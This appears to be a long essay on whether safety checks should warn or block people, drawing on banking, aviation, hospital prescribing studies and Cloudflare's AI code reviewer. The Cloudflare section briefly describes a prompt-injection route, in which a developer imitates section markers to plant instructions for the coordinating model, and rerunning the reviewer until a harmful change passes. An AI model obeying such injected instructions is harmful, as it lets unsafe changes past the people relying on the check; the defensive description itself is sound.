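The people assigned to watch didn't help either. A desk covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders, and another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error alone, on a separate risk screen that showed a large and growing short position instead of a long one. Human judgement did end the episode, once the trader had information that didn't come from the faulty screen.

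The two regulators fined the bank £27,766,200 and £33,880,000, after 30% discounts for settling. They treated the trader's mistake as the immediate cause and penalised the bank for its controls. Their decisions put responsibility on the check owner, who had chosen warnings where a block was possible.

### Binding oneself in advance

A restriction can express a person's will as well as frustrate it, as an episode in the *Odyssey* illustrates. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. When he begs, they obey the earlier order.

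The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, a person binds himself when he carries out one decision now to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. The first decision has to work through something in the outside world, such as a rope or a crew with orders, so resolving to be strong doesn't count.

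An engineer could bind herself in advance by asking the platform team to remove her override permission before she goes on call. If the automated reviewer then blocks her on Friday night, it is holding her to her own earlier decision, so it would be odd to call this a loss of human control.

Most hard stops aren't self-binding, because somebody else chose the rule. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster backed away from his earlier view of constitutions as a society binding itself for a similar reason, since the people who write them are often trying to bind others.

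The third premise therefore needs a more careful reading. The legitimacy of a hard stop depends on whether the people who made the rule had the right to make it. A firm has the right to decide what goes into its own product, but it would have a weaker claim over a doctor's professional duty to a patient.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that losing the power to give way can strengthen a person's position in a negotiation. If a sales manager is pressing the engineer to release the change before eight o'clock, the engineer is better off if she can truthfully say that she can't.

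In his later work on self-command, Schelling described a woman who asks her doctor not to give her an anaesthetic during childbirth, even if she pleads for it, and who then pleads for it. He didn't think the request she made calmly beforehand should automatically prevail. During labour, she knows something about the pain that she didn't know when she planned the birth.

Binding a person makes sense when their loss of judgement is predictable, and much less sense when they have learned something new. Ulysses knew beforehand that the Sirens would change his wishes but not the facts, so nothing he heard from them would be a good reason to untie him. But the engineer who finds on Friday that the database is already failing has learned a fact that the platform team didn't have when it wrote the rule.

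The main objection to this premise is that whoever wrote the rule, however calm, could not foresee every case. TCAS had this problem. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its commands if a crew went the wrong way, but its designers had restricted reversals so that pilots wouldn't lose trust in a system that reversed too often. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so no reversal came. The Boeing's crew followed the command to descend faster, which brought them closer to the Tupolev's height.

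The objection is right about the rule, but that doesn't mean the pilots should have had more discretion, because neither crew could have known that the reversal logic had this gap. It was better to improve the rule afterwards, and IFALPA notes that manufacturers developed a later version of TCAS partly to fix its reversals. A binding check needs an owner who keeps revising it and a stated exception for cases nobody foresaw. ICAO's rule makes an exception for advisories that would endanger the aircraft, though IFALPA stresses that such cases are extremely rare.

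Revising a check can go wrong too, since the people who own it also work under pressure. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. It didn't review the setting again until after the incident two years later. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have reduced the value of the shares sold.

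### Limits a pilot can and can't exceed

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about how firmly software should restrain a pilot. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements. In normal operation, they won't let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed its designed load or stall, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Boeing's 777 and 787 let the pilot override their limits. For example, the controls push back beyond a bank of about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep going.

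Boeing's version is a soft stop that takes muscular effort to override. The pilot has to keep pushing for as long as the override lasts, so nobody can dismiss it without noticing it. It therefore protects against habitual overrides much better than Citigroup's pop-up does.

Under the Airbus approach, a pilot about to hit a mountain can immediately pull the stick fully back and let the software find the steepest safe climb. The argument for Boeing's approach is that a pilot may need to overstress the airframe to save the aircraft. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull of around five times the force of gravity, far beyond the design limit. The aircraft landed with serious damage, and nobody died. However, the crew had first let the aircraft roll out of control, which modern limits of either kind would have resisted.

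In October 2008, by contrast, a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, and the flight computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The pilots couldn't immediately override the computers, and the plunges injured more than 100 people. The 737 MAX crashes had a similar trigger, although the software involved was meant to adjust the aircraft's handling, not to enforce a limit.

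A US Airways A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. US investigators found that its software limits let the captain pull fully back on the stick without risk of stalling, but that the software also damped his last attempts to raise the nose before the plane hit the water.

These incidents show that each design can help and harm, but not which is safer overall. Total accident rates can't settle that, because the two makers' aircraft differ in age, routes, operators and much else, and pilots rarely reach the limits. A fair test would give the same crews the same emergencies under both kinds of limit, including some in which the sensor readings are wrong. Without strong evidence of that kind, the choice should depend on whether the software is more likely to have wrong data than the pilot is to misjudge.

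### When a machine may act unasked

Flight limits and TCAS also raise the question of whether a machine should sometimes take over without waiting for permission. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human–Machine Systems* (2012), Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people and machines share control, used probability theory to argue that a machine should sometimes take authority from a person who has failed to do something the situation requires or is doing something it forbids. Many designers hold instead that the person must always have final authority.

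The core of such an argument fits in one inequality. Suppose a machine detects a danger, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *h* the probability that a person would deal with it in time. Let *L* be the loss if a real danger goes unhandled, and *C* the cost of intervening when nothing was wrong. If the intervention works whenever it is needed, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting for the person has an expected cost of *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. The machine should act unasked when waiting costs more:

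*p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The software firm's monitoring system can undo a change that has already gone live. Suppose half its alarms are real, an unhandled fault costs £100,000, and undoing a sound change costs £10,000. Acting at once then costs an average of £5,000 per alarm. On a weekday afternoon, when engineers would fix 95% of real faults in time, waiting costs only £2,500, so the system should alert them and wait. Late on Friday, when they would fix perhaps 40% in time, waiting costs £30,000, so the system should undo the change itself.

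The machine is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone can't determine how much authority it should have. Inagaki calls an arrangement that shifts authority in this way situation-adaptive autonomy.

The inequality strongly supports letting the autopilot fly TCAS advisories, because pilots handle many of them incorrectly, the loss is a collision, and an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet does little harm. It gives weaker support to software that pushes the nose down, because if the sensor is wrong, the needless intervention can destroy the aircraft, making *C* as large as *L*.

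The blocked database change is closer to the second of Inagaki and Sheridan's situations, in which the person is doing something the machine judges wrong. Here the person's disagreement can be evidence that the machine is mistaken. If engineers who have read the warning would insist on 45 of the 50 sound changes but only two of the nine faulty ones, the chance that a change is faulty falls from 15% to about 4% when its author still insists on it. If tired engineers would insist on eight of the nine faulty ones, the chance stays at 15%, and the firm learns nothing from the author's objection.

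So the premise about pressure matters even if people under pressure don't overrule checks more often, as long as their objections no longer help distinguish good work from bad. The Tupolev captain's choice to descend was uninformative in this way. He had given the order before TCAS issued its first command, so the order could not have reflected doubt about what TCAS had detected.

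## When a warning should become a stop

An author's objection to a check is informative only if authors object more often when the check is wrong than when it is right. Hospitals offer good evidence on whether they do, because prescribing software often warns doctors, and reviewers can later use patients' records to judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss a warning. Some hospitals have also replaced warnings with blocks and measured the effect.

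### A trial of a near-hard stop

Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, counts this among the very few drug interactions of proven importance. In August 2006 he and his colleagues began a randomised trial of a stop on prescribing the two together, and they published the result in 2010.

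*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which covered 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all resident physicians. For 985 clinicians, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. A doctor who still wanted the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy or enter that it was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which lifted the block without a pharmacist. Clinicians used the second route only seven times. The other 986 stayed under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. The trial therefore compared a near-hard stop with a phone call, not with an on-screen warning.

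The researchers counted a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the second group when an alert would have appeared. These are percentages of alerts, not clinicians, and 55 clinicians set off all 194. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

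The investigators also looked for harm every month, and found four patients whose treatment the stop had disrupted. One received the antibiotic three days late, and one critically ill patient didn't get a preventive course of it. Two others went without warfarin, for one day and three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board still ended the trial after about six months. The board had originally hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the stop would work that it doubted whether a control group was ethical.

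The four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 whose orders set off the alert. Nobody counted the bleeds the stop prevented, so Strom and Schinnar concluded that its benefits may or may not have outweighed its harms. David Bates, a physician who wrote the accompanying editorial, was especially worried about the delayed antibiotic. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* reports his argument that it was the best drug for some serious infections, and that going without it was riskier for those patients than the interaction. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 of its patients a year received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

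Strom thought the delays probably happened because doctors got distracted halfway through the order and never made the phone call. If so, much of the harm came from the awkward process for lifting the block, which a better design could improve. He still recommended hard stops extremely sparingly, when there is no alternative. His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

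### Hard stops compared with soft stops

The review by Powers and colleagues covers 32 studies of hard stops in patient-record software. Hard stops improved process measures, such as whether clinicians ordered the recommended test, in roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that examined them, and the share for outcomes was in the same range. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* gives a less favorable breakdown, with improvements in 11 of 15 studies of how hospitals delivered care but in only half of those that followed patients' health. These counts also don't measure the size of the improvements, and hospitals may be more willing to publish their successes.

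Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones. The hard stop worked better in three, including one where it saved money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked equally well. None of the four compared rates of patient harm. The review is therefore decent evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do more than soft stops, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they make patients safer.

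*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has far larger numbers but a weaker design. It examined an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where software sorts its objections to prescriptions into three levels that closely match an advisory flag, a soft stop and a hard stop. In 2024 the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions.

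| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital put different faults at different levels, so the table doesn't show what would happen if it moved a fault from one level to another. Doctors may have ignored reminders partly because the reminders were about trivial things. They could also get past a warning easily, since the hospital issued 97% of the flagged prescriptions for which they had typed a reason. A flagged prescription had broken a rule, but it would not necessarily have hurt anybody.

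### How often clinicians are right to dismiss a warning

Clinicians routinely dismiss medication warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Recent figures from single hospitals are at or above the top of that range. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* describes hospital records with 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023, of which 98% were overridden.

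The Alabama prescribers treated serious warnings almost exactly like minor ones. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.7% of alerts where the drug ordered was itself on the patient's allergy list, apparently out of pure habit. Doctors there also told the researchers that they often cleared alerts by picking a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

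But most of the warnings may have deserved dismissal. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before, and in 52% the patient had taken it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, but they concede that doctors dismissing alerts out of habit might also explain their data. An override rate can't separate the two explanations, because if nearly every alert is wrong, a doctor who reads them all will override nearly as many as one who clicks through everything.

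A user who overrides an alert may still intend to follow it up. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

Reviewers have to read patients' records to find out whether clinicians were right to override an alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, and the figure depended heavily on the type of alert. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, but 14% to 57% for alerts about drugs that are risky in older patients. For drug-interaction alerts, it was 0% to 95%, a spread so wide that it must partly reflect differences in the software and in the reviewers'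 standards.

Adrian Wong and colleagues followed six intensive care units at one institution from July 2016 to April 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* reports that 81.6% of 2,448 overrides were appropriate. Inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with potential or definite harm from a drug, according to CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's affiliated hospitals.

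Those studies looked only at alerts that clinicians had overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) also examined alerts that doctors in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital had apparently obeyed. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts against the patients' records and considered only 28 (about 7%) relevant to the patient. Doctors heeded 13 of those. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they rightly ignored 340 and wrongly obeyed eight, and the reviewers couldn't decide about the other six.

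The Seoul doctors had some ability to tell good warnings from bad, heeding about 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers sampled from the 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode most, and agreement among the reviewers was only fair to moderate.

The same study casts doubt on how other researchers measure compliance. According to the computer log, doctors obeyed 182 of the 382 alerts, but in most of those cases a doctor prescribed the same thing to the same patient again within 48 hours. The ten-minute window in Strom's trial would have missed many such reorders, so the 57% may overstate how many doctors gave up the combination.

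Clinicians override better-targeted warnings less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns an alert that appears when a doctor orders a common type of painkiller for a patient whose genes slow its breakdown. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had a previous prescription for that type of painkiller and about 4% otherwise. One would hope for a difference in that direction, since a patient who has already tolerated a drug is less likely to be harmed by it. But doctors could also be simply renewing what the patient was already taking.

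### The condition for blocking

These studies supply what is needed to work out when a warning should become a block. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged piece of work is harmful, *L* the loss if harmful work goes through, and *D* the cost of a false stop. Let *h* be the chance that a person who is only warned halts harmful work, and *f* the chance that they halt sound work. (In the earlier calculation about engineers' overrides, *f* stood for the share of correct blocks they overrode, which is 1 − *h* here.)

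With a soft stop, harmful work gets through when the person ignores a correct warning, and sound work stops when the person obeys a mistaken one. The expected cost of each flag is:

*p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

With a hard stop, no harmful work gets through, but all the flagged sound work stops. The expected cost is:

(1 − *p*) × *D*

Subtracting the second part of the soft stop's cost from both sides shows that the hard stop is cheaper when:

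*p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *D*

The left side of the inequality is the harm that people would let through despite the warning. The right side is the delay to sound work that they would correctly have pushed through. The inequality is the same as for a machine that acts unasked, except that a warned person sometimes abandons sound work, so a soft stop already causes some of the false stops that a hard stop would.

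In the Friday example, the AI reviewer blocks 59 changes a week and is right about nine, so *p* is about 0.15. Suppose this time that a serious fault costs the firm $20,000 and a false stop costs $500 in lost work. Suppose also that engineers who are only warned withdraw half of the harmful changes and a fifth of the sound ones, so *h* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.2. The left side is 0.15 × 0.5 × 20,000, or $1,500 per flag, and the right side is 0.85 × 0.8 × 500, or $340, so the firm should block the change.

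Suppose that the engineers are much better at recognising a correct warning and withdraw 95% of the harmful changes. The left side falls to 0.15 × 0.05 × 20,000, or $150, while the right side stays at $340, so the firm should warn them and let them decide.

| Arrangement | Expected cost per flag if engineers heed half of the correct warnings | If they heed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $3,000 | $3,000 |
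| Soft stop | $1,585 | $235 |
| Hard stop | $425 | $425 |

The reviewer is the same in both columns, with the same precision and recall. Dividing through shows how the two kinds of accuracy trade off. The hard stop is better when:

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *h*) < (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*L* ÷ *D*)

The left side is how many times likelier engineers are to insist on a sound change than on a harmful one. The right side combines the odds that a flag is correct, 9 to 50, with the stakes, 40 to 1, and comes to 7.2. Engineers who heed half the correct warnings score 1.6 and should be blocked. Those who heed 95% score 16 and should only be warned. (When a fault cost 20 false stops, the same reasoning gave the earlier threshold of 3.6.)

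A change in the engineers' discernment therefore matters as much as a change in the check's accuracy. Halving the engineers' score strengthens the case for blocking exactly as much as doubling the odds that a flag is correct. Two firms with the same reviewer could reasonably make different decisions about blocking if their engineers differ in discernment.

### Counting overrides

A firm can apply the inequality without estimating *p*, *h* and *f* separately. One side covers wrong overrides, which let harm through, and the other covers right overrides, which rescue sound work. The firm can run the check as a soft stop for a few months, review a sample of the overrides, and count how many were right for each one that was wrong. Blocking is worthwhile if one harmful piece of work does more damage than that many false stops.

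The hospital studies already contain such counts.

| Setting | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Right for each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul emergency department (Park and colleagues) | 340 | 15 | 23 |
| Six intensive care units (Becker's Hospital Review) | about 2,000 | about 450 | 4.4 |
| Software firm, engineers heed half of correct warnings | 40 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Software firm, engineers heed 95% | 40 | 0.45 | 89 |

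On these figures, the Seoul hospital should have turned its alerts into blocks only if ignoring a relevant alert did more than 23 times as much harm, on average, as wrongly holding up a prescription. In the intensive care units, the threshold was only 4.4 times. It is hard to say whether either hospital met its threshold. Most inappropriate overrides hurt nobody, which keeps *L* small, but an emergency patient who waits for an antibiotic can be seriously harmed, which makes *D* large.

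The count can be wrong if reviewers use the wrong standard for a correct flag. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) reports that most alerts from one hospital system had correct content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. Reviewers who count every alert with correct content will get a much higher *p* than those who count only the relevant ones, and will block too much.

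The rule can also be wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose afterward. If the alert caused the rise, a doctor who ignored it was protecting the patient, but an audit against the hospital's own rule would have counted the override as an error.

The other difficulty is that *D* varies from one case to the next. In the first version of the Friday example, blocking is better only if a false stop costs less than about $2,200. If the database is already failing and every hour costs the firm $20,000, blocking a sound repair costs far more than that, and a warning is better even though the engineers heed only half of the correct warnings. The same problem arose in the Philadelphia trial, where the stop was probably right for most patients but wrong for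 those with a serious infection for whom a day's wait mattered.

Urgency may well lower *h* too, since a tired engineer in the middle of an outage is worse at recognising a correct warning. But even if *h* fell to its minimum of zero, the left side of the inequality would be $3,000, so a warning would still be better than a block if a false stop cost more than about $4,400. *D* also depends on how long somebody takes to lift a mistaken block, so a firm that staffs its appeals well can justify blocking more.

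### Learned dismissal

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but it can change as people learn from the warnings they get. If five in six of the reviewer's warnings are wrong, engineers who began by reading each one carefully will find that doing so rarely helps. In the Friday example, the soft stop is the better choice only while *h* stays above about 89%. A firm could therefore measure 95% in the first month, choose the soft stop on good evidence, and be wrong by the summer even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

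Even the near-hard stop in Philadelphia lost some of its effect after three months. In Shanghai, pharmacists tightened the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray in April 2024, and the share of flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. Both declines are consistent with people learning to dismiss the warnings, but neither study can show that this was the cause, because the mix of prescriptions may also have changed.

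Frequent warnings also make people pay less attention to each one. A doctor in Alabama who gets an average of 11 allergy alerts per patient probably pays less attention to every other pop-up. The formula counts the sound work that a false alert halts, but not the correct warnings that people dismiss because of it. This is a reason to remove bad warnings before turning any into stops. If the hospital suppressed alerts about drugs that patients had already tolerated, *p* would rise for the remaining alerts, and *h* might rise too.

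A high override rate does not always indicate fatigue, because an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026).

### Rare disasters

An average loss of $20,000 may come from many faults that cost a few hundred dollars each and one that could ruin the firm. An audit of several hundred overrides will probably include no ruinous fault, so its estimate of *L* will be too low.

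A group of government hospitals in Saudi Arabia learned from a single case that a warning may not be enough. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse all bypassed an allergy alert, and the patient was harmed. All three could have caught the mistake, but they had got used to the same kind of alert, so their failures weren't independent. Severe reactions are rare enough that each of them could have dismissed such alerts for years without consequence. The hospital group's rate of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, was 18.6 per 100,000 uses of antimicrobial drugs.

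The group turned only some of its allergy alerts into stops. It listed symptoms of a severe reaction, such as a swollen throat or cardiac arrest. The software now halts an order only if the patient has had one of those symptoms from the same drug, and a second prescriber must sign the order before it can proceed. The designers debated extending the stop to related drugs and voted against it. Patients who react to one painkiller can often take another, and barring the whole drug family could push doctors towards opioids. The stop went live in 2023, and because severe reactions are rare, the team planned to monitor it for two years. The design is promising, but its effect is still unproven.

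Applying the formula separately to each kind of fault leads to the same conclusion. Suppose some of the reviewer's flags are for changes that would permanently delete customer data, at a cost of $2 million each. Even if engineers heed 95% of the correct warnings, the left side is 0.15 × 0.05 × 2,000,000, or $15,000, against $340 on the right. A soft stop would be the better choice only if they heeded more than 99.8% of those warnings, which is too much to expect of people on a Friday night. The firm can put a hard stop on irreversible deletions and leave warnings on everything else.

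The limit Citigroup lacked would have been a stop of this kind. Hardly any sound order would have reached it, so the right side of the inequality would have been close to zero.

### People who get round the stop

Hospitals in the review by Powers and colleagues found that a hard stop can fail, although the formula assumes that it stops everything it flags. At one hospital, software wouldn't let doctors finish a certain type of note until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors recorded it no more often than before, and some reported avoiding that type of note. At another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. At a third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

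A little bypassing doesn't change the answer much. Suppose that a share *b* of engineers get round each block, whether their change is sound or harmful. The hard stop's cost per flag becomes:

*p* × *b* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × *D*

In the first version of the Friday example, the hard stop is still better than the soft one until *b* reaches about 45%. If the engineers who bypass it are mostly those with harmful changes, because they are the most rushed, the hard stop loses its advantage at a lower *b*.

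An engineer can also get around a stop by running the AI reviewer again. The firm's reviewer catches nine of ten harmful changes, so if each run were independent, an engineer who submitted a harmful change up to three times would get it through 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). The firm can prevent this by keeping the first verdict until the engineer makes a substantive edit to the change.

Bypassing also does damage that *b* doesn't capture. An override leaves a record that the firm can audit, but a doctor who types a false value to avoid a stop corrupts the patient's history. The next doctor will rely on that history. If engineers bypassed a check, their firm would also see fewer blocks and conclude that they had improved.

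In the studies where clinicians accepted hard stops, the hospitals had involved them in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. Researchers in one study credited the low number of stops for this acceptance. A US medication-safety body, whose advice is summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), similarly recommends including physicians and pharmacists in the decision to introduce a hard stop, so that they have less reason to work around it.

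## Overrides that are allowed but cost something

Some checks bind the operator but let someone release the work, which places them between a warning that anyone can dismiss and a block that nobody can lift. Such a check can keep most of the protection of a hard stop and still let through the repair that ends an outage. This requires that overriding burden the operator in a way that deters people with harmful work more than people with sound work.

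In the Friday example, engineers who were only warned insisted on 80% of the sound changes and half of the harmful ones, and a soft stop cost the firm $1,585 per flag against $425 for a hard stop. Suppose the firm keeps the block but lets a colleague on call lift it, and the colleague agrees to 90% of the sound requests and 15% of the harmful ones. Then 72% of the sound changes get through, along with 7.5% of the harmful ones, and the cost per flag is:

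0.15 × 0.075 × 20,000 + 0.85 × 0.28 × 500 = $344

The colleague's time adds about $19 if each request takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour. Release by a colleague is therefore better than the hard stop only if the colleague approves fewer than about 19% of the harmful requests. If the colleague approves every request, the block works like a soft stop with an added wait.

### What an override can cost

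The colleague on call is an example of two-person release. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes a version called delegated bypass, in which a developer whose work contains restricted content must ask a designated group for permission to submit it, and must remove the content if the group refuses. Having to ask deters people from releasing work they would struggle to explain, and it brings in somebody who may not share the deadline. The safeguard weakens when the second person stops examining requests. That person often hears only the author's account, may want the same favour next week, and may report to the author. It also weakens when the second person is absent. If a human reviewer has blocked a change and isn't available, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss the block, unless the owners restrict that power.

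Asking for a reason is a smaller burden. It deters people who haven't read the warning, at least at first, because they have nothing to type. The effect fades when people learn to give a stock answer, like the Alabama doctors who picked the default option. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) also found many predefined or uninformative reasons in the access logs of a hospital where staff could open patient records through an exception mechanism. But the informative ones helped the researchers work out how the system could meet those needs without exceptions. Typed reasons may therefore help the check's owner more than they deter overrides, and the firm should probably ask what fact the check lacked instead of offering a menu.

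A compulsory delay discourages impulsive overrides and gives other people time to object. But it is most expensive in an emergency, when a good override matters most. If an outage costs the firm $20,000 an hour, a ten-minute wait costs about $3,300, while the same wait before somebody permanently deletes customer data costs almost nothing. Delays become less effective as people learn to plan around them, for example by asking for an override before they know whether they will need one.

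An expiry date limits how far an exception can spread beyond the case that justified it. GitHub applies the same idea to ordinary approvals. It records the state of a change when a reviewer approves it, and owners can have the approval lapse if the author then alters the change. Without that setting, an engineer could get a harmless edit approved and add the risky part afterwards. Over time, though, people start renewing exceptions automatically, and where renewal is tedious, they ask for longer ones. As a compromise, GitHub also lets owners keep earlier approvals valid as long as someone other than the last person to submit work has approved the newest version.

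The last device is the break-glass override, named after the panel over a fire alarm. It is always available, but each use is recorded and reviewed afterwards. It suits emergencies because it adds no burden at the moment of use. It deters only people who expect someone to read the record, which is less likely when there are many overrides. At the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, staff used exceptions so often that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions, and the log was too large for anyone to audit for misuse. Review also comes too late to prevent harm, so it is a poor safeguard on its own for actions that can't be undone.

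### Cloudflare's AI reviewer

Cloudflare, a US company whose network carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, runs an AI code reviewer that can block its engineers, described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026). When an engineer asks to merge a change, up to seven specialised AI agents examine it for security, performance, code quality and other matters. Each labels its findings as critical (the change will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning (a measurable regression or concrete risk) or a suggestion. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, drops speculative findings and gives a verdict.

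| What the agents found | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves the change |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approves the change with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws its earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Blocks the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately biased the system towards approval and told the agents not to flag things such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026 the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds and cost $0.98, and 1% of reviews took longer than 10 minutes and 21 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average and each merge request had an average of 2.7, so checking a merge request cost a little over $3.

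If a human reviewer comments "break glass", Cloudflare's system approves the change regardless of what the agents found. The system checks for the comment before it starts the review, so the override still works when the AI model's provider has an outage. Engineers used the override 288 times in the month, in 0.6% of merge requests, and Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other.

The figure is less informative than it looks because it counts all merge requests, and the reviewer can't have blocked most of them. The agents logged 7,425 critical findings. If each was in a different merge request, the 288 overrides would be about 4% of blocked merge requests. If blocked merge requests averaged three critical findings each, the overrides would be about 12%. Both percentages are rough, because later reviews repeat any finding the developer hasn't fixed. Some of the 288 may have been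 urgent fixes that nobody wanted to hold up for a review, rather than disagreements with the reviewer.

Developers can also prevail by replying to a finding. If they reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved, and Cloudflare's description makes no exception for critical findings. If they reply "I disagree", the coordinating model reads the justification and either closes the finding or argues back, so a flat refusal gets less scrutiny than a reasoned objection. Cloudflare counted the break-glass comments but gave no count of these replies, so 0.6% is a lower bound on how often developers prevail.

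A low override rate also doesn't show that the blocks were right. An engineer who thinks a block is mistaken can often satisfy the reviewer in five minutes by adding a needless safeguard, which is less trouble than finding someone to override it. The override count leaves out these mistaken blocks. In the Friday example, five in six blocks are wrong, yet the firm could still report an override rate as low as Cloudflare's if complying were easy enough. To learn whether its blocks are right, Cloudflare would have to have engineers judge a sample of blocked changes, including those whose authors complied, without seeing the reviewer's verdict.

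Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewer's agents can see a change and the surrounding code but don't know all the reasons behind a system's design, and can't confirm that every other affected system has been updated to match. An engineer's objection about design therefore deserves more weight than one disputing a plain coding error. Cloudflare also closed a bypass. The coordinator's instructions include the developer's own description of the change, so a developer could have added new instructions by imitating the markers between sections. The system now strips those markers out.

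### A drug cabinet in Nashville

On 26 December 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ordered Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. RaDonda Vaught, an experienced nurse who was training a new colleague that day, went to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet. These cabinets normally release a drug after a pharmacist has checked the order.

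Vaught typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which gave access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. The screen showed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap had a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught didn't check the name on the vial again, and she left after giving the injection. Half an hour after she opened the cabinet, staff were trying to resuscitate the patient, who died the next day.

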